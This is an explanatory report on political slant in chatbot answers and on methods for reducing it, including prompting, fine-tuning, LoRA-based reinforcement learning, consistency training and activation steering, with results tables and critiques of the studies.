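Some individual answers moved much further than the average. When a Republican in Ohio who cared most about the price of prescription drugs asked whom to vote for, the answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the answer scored 0 with memory off, but with memory on it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A single pair of answers can differ by chance, so the average is better evidence.

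The average effect is tiny next to the shifts in Fu and colleagues' experiment, which reached 9 points on a 20-point scale. The two studies tested different models, and a memory of someone's past conversations is a much weaker cue than a paragraph about their politics. Many of the Princeton questions also asked for information rather than an opinion. ChatGPT may have been responding to details other than users' politics. If it remembered that a user was a farmer, for example, it might have said more about tariffs, which could favour one party.

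The analysis is preliminary, and according to the project, the numbers may change. The analysis also measures only the effect of memory. Even with memory off, a chatbot often has access to a user's name and approximate location, so the comparison answers may have been slightly personalised too.

If the result holds up, the usual tests of neutrality miss a lean that depends on the user, because they send questions to a model that knows nothing about the person asking. Averaging over real users would not reveal it either, because the shifts for Democrats and Republicans would largely cancel out.

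## Methods for making answers more balanced

A developer can try to correct a model's lean toward one side by instructing the model, training it further, or changing its internal calculations while it writes. Instructions take almost no effort to add and are easy to remove. Further training changes the model's default answer, so it also works when nobody has asked for neutrality.

### Instructions

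A prompt for balance can specify the sides to cover, the length and order of the cases, and whether to attribute arguments to the people who make them. A prompt about the minimum wage might read: "Give the best case for raising it and the best case for leaving it alone, in about 100 words each and in random order. Attribute each argument, and don't say who is right."

Such a prompt still leaves the model to choose the arguments and the words. "Economists have found that a higher minimum wage reduces employment" and "Business groups claim that a higher minimum wage reduces employment" both attribute the argument, but the second makes it sound less credible. "It raises pay, but it reduces employment" also leaves a different impression from "It reduces employment, but it raises pay". *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* lists 38 ways a text can favour one side while appearing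 objective. A developer could include the whole list in the prompt, but the model would have to detect slant in its own answers, and models are unreliable at detecting slant.

Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL*, measured how much instructions alone can make answers more neutral. They tested a Google model with about 20 billion parameters on 1,190 questions about contested topics. Adding instructions raised the share of neutral answers from about 40% to 80%, but partly because the model gave readers less information. The share of answers with supporting details, such as facts or examples, fell from 56% to 35%, and the share that oversimplified the issue rose from 34% to 58%.

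Claude shows a similar trade-off. Anthropic adds instructions on even-handedness to conversations on Claude.ai, but not to requests that developers send directly to the model. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* compared Claude Opus 4.7 with and without these instructions on matched requests about left-wing and right-wing subjects. The instructions raised the score for even tone and framing from 39.3% to 50.8% and lowered the score for helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two barely changed. Some of the drop in helpfulness occurred because the judge counts hedging and unrequested counterarguments as unhelpful, though a user who wanted a balanced answer might find them helpful.

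### Training on example answers

The simplest form of further training is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects example answers and adjusts the model's parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to each successive word in those answers. The model learns to imitate the examples, including their faults.

Rozado used this method to make an early moderate model, DepolarizingGPT, in the same study in which he gave political questionnaires to 24 chat models. He fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 14,293 passages. Some came from the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank, and from Steve McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics*. GPT-3.5 generated others based on the principles of the institute and the book, which aim to integrate left-wing and right-wing perspectives. The fine-tuned model scored close to the centre on the questionnaires.

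The same fine-tuning method also produced a left-wing model, from sources such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, and a right-wing one, from sources such as *National Review* and *The American Conservative*. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't make a model neutral by itself, and any balance has to come from the examples. DepolarizingGPT's examples expressed a middle position, based on one think tank's idea of how to reconcile left and right. Rozado reports that this model's views were consistently moderate, so its central score did not come from strong left-wing and right-wing views cancelling out. The questionnaires can't measure whether it would describe each side's case in terms that side would accept.

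### Google's reinforcement learning from 300 answers

Fine-tuning on good answers doesn't use bad ones, which are easier to write. Reinforcement learning can use both because it needs only a score for each answer. Hoffmann and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with an unusually small set of examples.

Four writers with different backgrounds produced 300 questions and answers on 89 contested American topics. They criticised each other's drafts and dropped any example they still disagreed on after two rounds. Three to five raters then scored each answer from 0 to 5. On the legal drinking age, an angry complaint that people can die for their country before they can buy a drink scored 0. A calm answer that gave only the case for a lower age scored 2. An answer that began "There are two main points of view" and briefly explained both scored 4.

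The training had three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the 132 best answers.
2. Train a reward model on all 300 answers to predict the raters' scores.
3. Have the fine-tuned model answer questions, score its answers with the reward model, and adjust it towards answers with higher scores.

At every step the researchers left the original parameters alone and trained a small add-on called an adapter. A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. The adapter method, LoRA, replaces a matrix W with

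W + B × A

where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and training changes only B and A. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. With the setting used here, B has 4 columns and A has 4 rows, so together they contain only 40,000. The reward model's adapter had about 4 million numbers in total, or 0.02% of the model's size.

The table compares this method with others on the same model. Each cell gives the result on the 89 training topics, then on 30 topics not used in training. All rows except the first include the instructions. "Best of ten" means that the untrained model wrote ten answers and the reward model picked one.

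| Method | Neutral | Has supporting details | Oversimplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training or instructions | 40% / 43% | 56% / 55% | 37% / 27% |
| Instructions only | 81% / 80% | 37% / 31% | 58% / 57% |
| Best of ten | 87% / 86% | 70% / 69% | 16% / 15% |
| Fine-tuning, all parameters | 95% / 92% | 80% / 54% | 42% / 53% |
| Fine-tuning, small adapter | 97% / 98% | 58% / 66% | 31% / 31% |
| Reinforcement learning, all parameters | 97% / 95% | 84% / 63% | 38% / 38% |
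| Reinforcement learning, small adapter | 99% / 99% | 85% / 86% | 8% / 9% |

Reinforcement learning with a small adapter did best on every measure. It beat fine-tuning with a small adapter by only about two percentage points on neutrality, but its answers had far more detail and much less oversimplification. It also worked as well on new topics as on old ones. The two methods that changed every parameter gave much less detail on new topics, probably because they had enough capacity to memorise facts about the old ones.

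The method depends on fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning. Without fine-tuning, reinforcement learning produced neutral answers 84% of the time on the training topics, compared with 87% for best of ten. This is probably because reinforcement learning strengthens good answers that the model already writes, and the model wrote too few of them without fine-tuning. Best of ten is a reasonable alternative for developers who can't retrain a model, although it takes about ten times as much computing for each answer.

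A larger model graded all these answers. On the 300 human-written examples, it agreed with the raters' verdict 95% of the time, compared with 91% for the average individual rater. Because the grader has a 5% error rate, a gap between 97% and 99% is weak evidence of a real difference. The differences in detail and oversimplification are larger, so they are more convincing.

The scoring does not check whether the details are true. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party. One published answer from the trained model instead states that the Court ruled that the practice "is not unconstitutional". The false statement sounds specific and impartial, so a reward for neutral, detailed prose would encourage it. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their model invents facts and that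 this training is unlikely to help.

The examples can also teach a model a slant or a formula. One answer on the drinking age scored 4.33, higher than the one with "two main points of view". The higher-scoring answer gives the case for keeping the limit at 21, introduces the case for 18 with "However", and ends by saying that a "growing number of people" favour a change. Under the list of techniques in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, both the "However" and the unsupported claim of growing support would count as favouring the second side. A model trained on many such answers might learn to end with the case for reform.

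The researchers also departed from Wikipedia's rule on evidence. They excluded topics on which scientists agree, according to an earlier version of the study, *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025). On the remaining topics, an answer may give equal weight to a peer-reviewed study and a widespread moral view. This suits the question of when adulthood begins, but it works much less well for the effect of the drinking age on road deaths, where readers need to know which claims have evidence behind them.

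### Consistency training

Scoring answers one at a time can miss a double standard, because each answer might be defensible on its own even when the difference between them is hard to defend. When *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, the model listed ten faults of the religion and its institutions. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and criticised particular laws, governments and extremist movements.

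The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley, trained the open model Qwen3-14B to treat such requests alike. They started from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and made about 1,000 prompts of two types. Half have the form "Tell me how good X is" or "Tell me how bad X is", where X is a policy, position or person associated with the left or the right. A judge scored each reply from 0, for a refusal or extreme hedging, to 5, for direct and thoughtful help. Training rewarded scores of 4 and 5 and penalised the rest.

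The other half have the form "Tell me about X". For each of these topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two anchor texts, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The judge reads the anchors and places the model's reply on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), where 3 is halfway between them. It also gives the reply a helpfulness grade, and the reward is the product of the two results:

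| Reply | Slant score 1 or 5 | Slant score 2 or 4 | Slant score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive and helpful | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Sits on the fence | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores keeps a model from getting a high reward for balanced replies that avoid the substance. Such a reply gets 4 even if it is perfectly balanced, while a helpful reply with a slight slant gets 6. For each prompt, the model writes several replies, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If four replies get 12, 6, 4 and 0, the average is 5.5, so the first two become more likely.

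Training applies the same standard to every reply and never compares a reply about the left with its counterpart about the right. A separate test then makes that comparison, using 1,000 pairs of requests about 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. GPT-5.5 judged how evenly the two replies in each pair treated their subjects and how helpful each reply was.

| Model | Even tone and framing | Helpfulness |
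|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Unlike Claude's instructions, training improved both scores. The trained model also had the highest average score under three other judges, so the gain does not depend on using GPT-5.5 as the judge. However, all the judges used the same list of techniques, so the gain still depends on the researchers' definition of bias.

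The paper calls its second measure "Helpfulness Consistency", but the score is an average over single replies. A model that helped one side fully and the other not at all would score 50%, the same as one that half-helped both. Anthropic's paired prompts distinguish these cases by comparing the help each side gets. On the paired prompts, the model's score rose from 82% to 98% after training, and its refusals fell from 4% to zero. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored 90%.

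The definition of balance depends on the anchors. Suppose the left anchor on the minimum wage argues strongly for a rise and the right anchor raises only a few mild doubts. A reply halfway between them would favour a rise, but training would reward it as neutral. The researchers audited anchors from four models and found that the left and right texts differed enough to be usable in 97.6% of Gemini's pairs but only 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. The audit mainly measures how far apart the anchors are, so it doesn't establish that they are equally far from neutral. Anchors written by people from each side would be a better safeguard.

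Some of the test pairs aren't really counterparts. One matches "Systemic Racism" with "Rugged Individualism", and the test includes requests to argue that each is good. A careful writer would treat those two requests very differently, but the scoring counts different treatment as bias. It therefore favors an unusual kind of false balance, in which subjects that don't deserve equal treatment get it.

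The test also rewards models for accepting loaded premises. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90% for helpfulness when the prompt began "Argue that", which openly requests one side, but 39% when it began "Tell me how", as in "Tell me how bad capitalism is". The second wording presupposes a verdict, and a model that questions the verdict loses marks for hedging. If a neutral answer should challenge such a premise, Claude lost some of those marks for answering well.

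Treating both sides alike did not make the model's own preferences neutral. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of American policies, then placed it on an axis derived from politicians' simulated choices, where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Ted Cruz at +10.6. Training moved the model from −8.1 to −5.0, which is closer to the centre but still clearly on the Democratic side.

All the helpfulness scores come from political prompts, so they provide little evidence about skills such as programming, which narrow training can damage. The developer trained an adapter here too, so removing it would restore the original model.

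### Steering a model's internal states

Researchers can also intervene while a model is writing. The model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of layers. If one direction in the space of possible activations corresponds to political leaning, moving the activations along it should change the slant of the text.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found such directions in three small models. They prompted each model to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians and recorded its activations. A weighted sum of the activations ranked politicians left out of the fitting in nearly the same order as scores based on their voting records, with a correlation of about 0.85. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation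 fell to about 0.15. The same weighted sums also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, so the models had not just memorised the politicians' scores.

Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations made essays on nine issues more conservative or more liberal, though more reliably on some issues than on others. Adding too large a multiple made the text incoherent. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that directions found with English text also shifted Llama 3.1 8B's answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

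A developer who wants neutral text needs to remove a slant, which has proved harder than adding one. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find the direction that best separates Republican from Democratic text in Llama 3.1 8B. If h is the list of activations and d is that direction, with length 1, this formula removes the partisan part:

new h = h − (h · d) × d

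The product h · d measures how far h extends along d. If h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), then h · d is 3 and the new h is (0, 4).

Removing the partisan part worked on some prompts and failed on others. The model completed a sentence about Bernie Sanders with plain biography, and it completed one about a $15 minimum wage by mentioning both benefits for workers and costs for businesses. But it still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care" and warned that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what the formula removed.

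Pushing the model along the direction could also make it invent sources, which is a worse side effect. When pushed to the left, it cited an Economic Policy Institute study that found benefits from a $15 minimum wage. When pushed to the right, it cited a Cato Institute study that put the cost at $1,200 per family. In other answers, it attributed statements to real politicians that Tam could not trace to them. A developer who pushed the model to the right to correct a left-wing lean could therefore get invented conservative sources instead of a balanced answer.

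*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares a post-trained model with its base version. The base version completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained version called the subject complex and began to list arguments on both sides. It responded similarly to the other political prompts among the study's 84, although its activations still carried partisan information.

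Tam also pushed both versions along narrower directions for particular partisan themes, such as attacks on President Biden. This changed the base version's text but left the post-trained version balanced. Tam concludes that post-training cuts the link between the model's partisan knowledge and its writing, and calls the resulting neutrality a mask. But the link can't be fully cut, because pushing along the main partisan direction did change the post-trained model's answers in the other study. The narrower pushes also had a much weaker partisan effect, with the strongest moving the model's partisan score by about 1.5 points, compared with 12 for an equally large push along the main direction.

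The word "mask" also seems misleading because it implies that a truly neutral model would have no partisan knowledge. A model has to know what each side thinks and how each side talks to write a good balanced answer. Erasing that knowledge could make its account of both sides worse.

*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) steers models towards a neutral point in several languages and checks that this doesn't reduce the quality of the text. It measures slant with statements from the Political Compass Test, but a model that ignores the statements also scores near zero, which counts as neutral. Its quality score covers length, coherence and variety of vocabulary, so it would not detect an invented study. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a single left-right axis can mix up different political concepts,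 and they use several dimensions instead.
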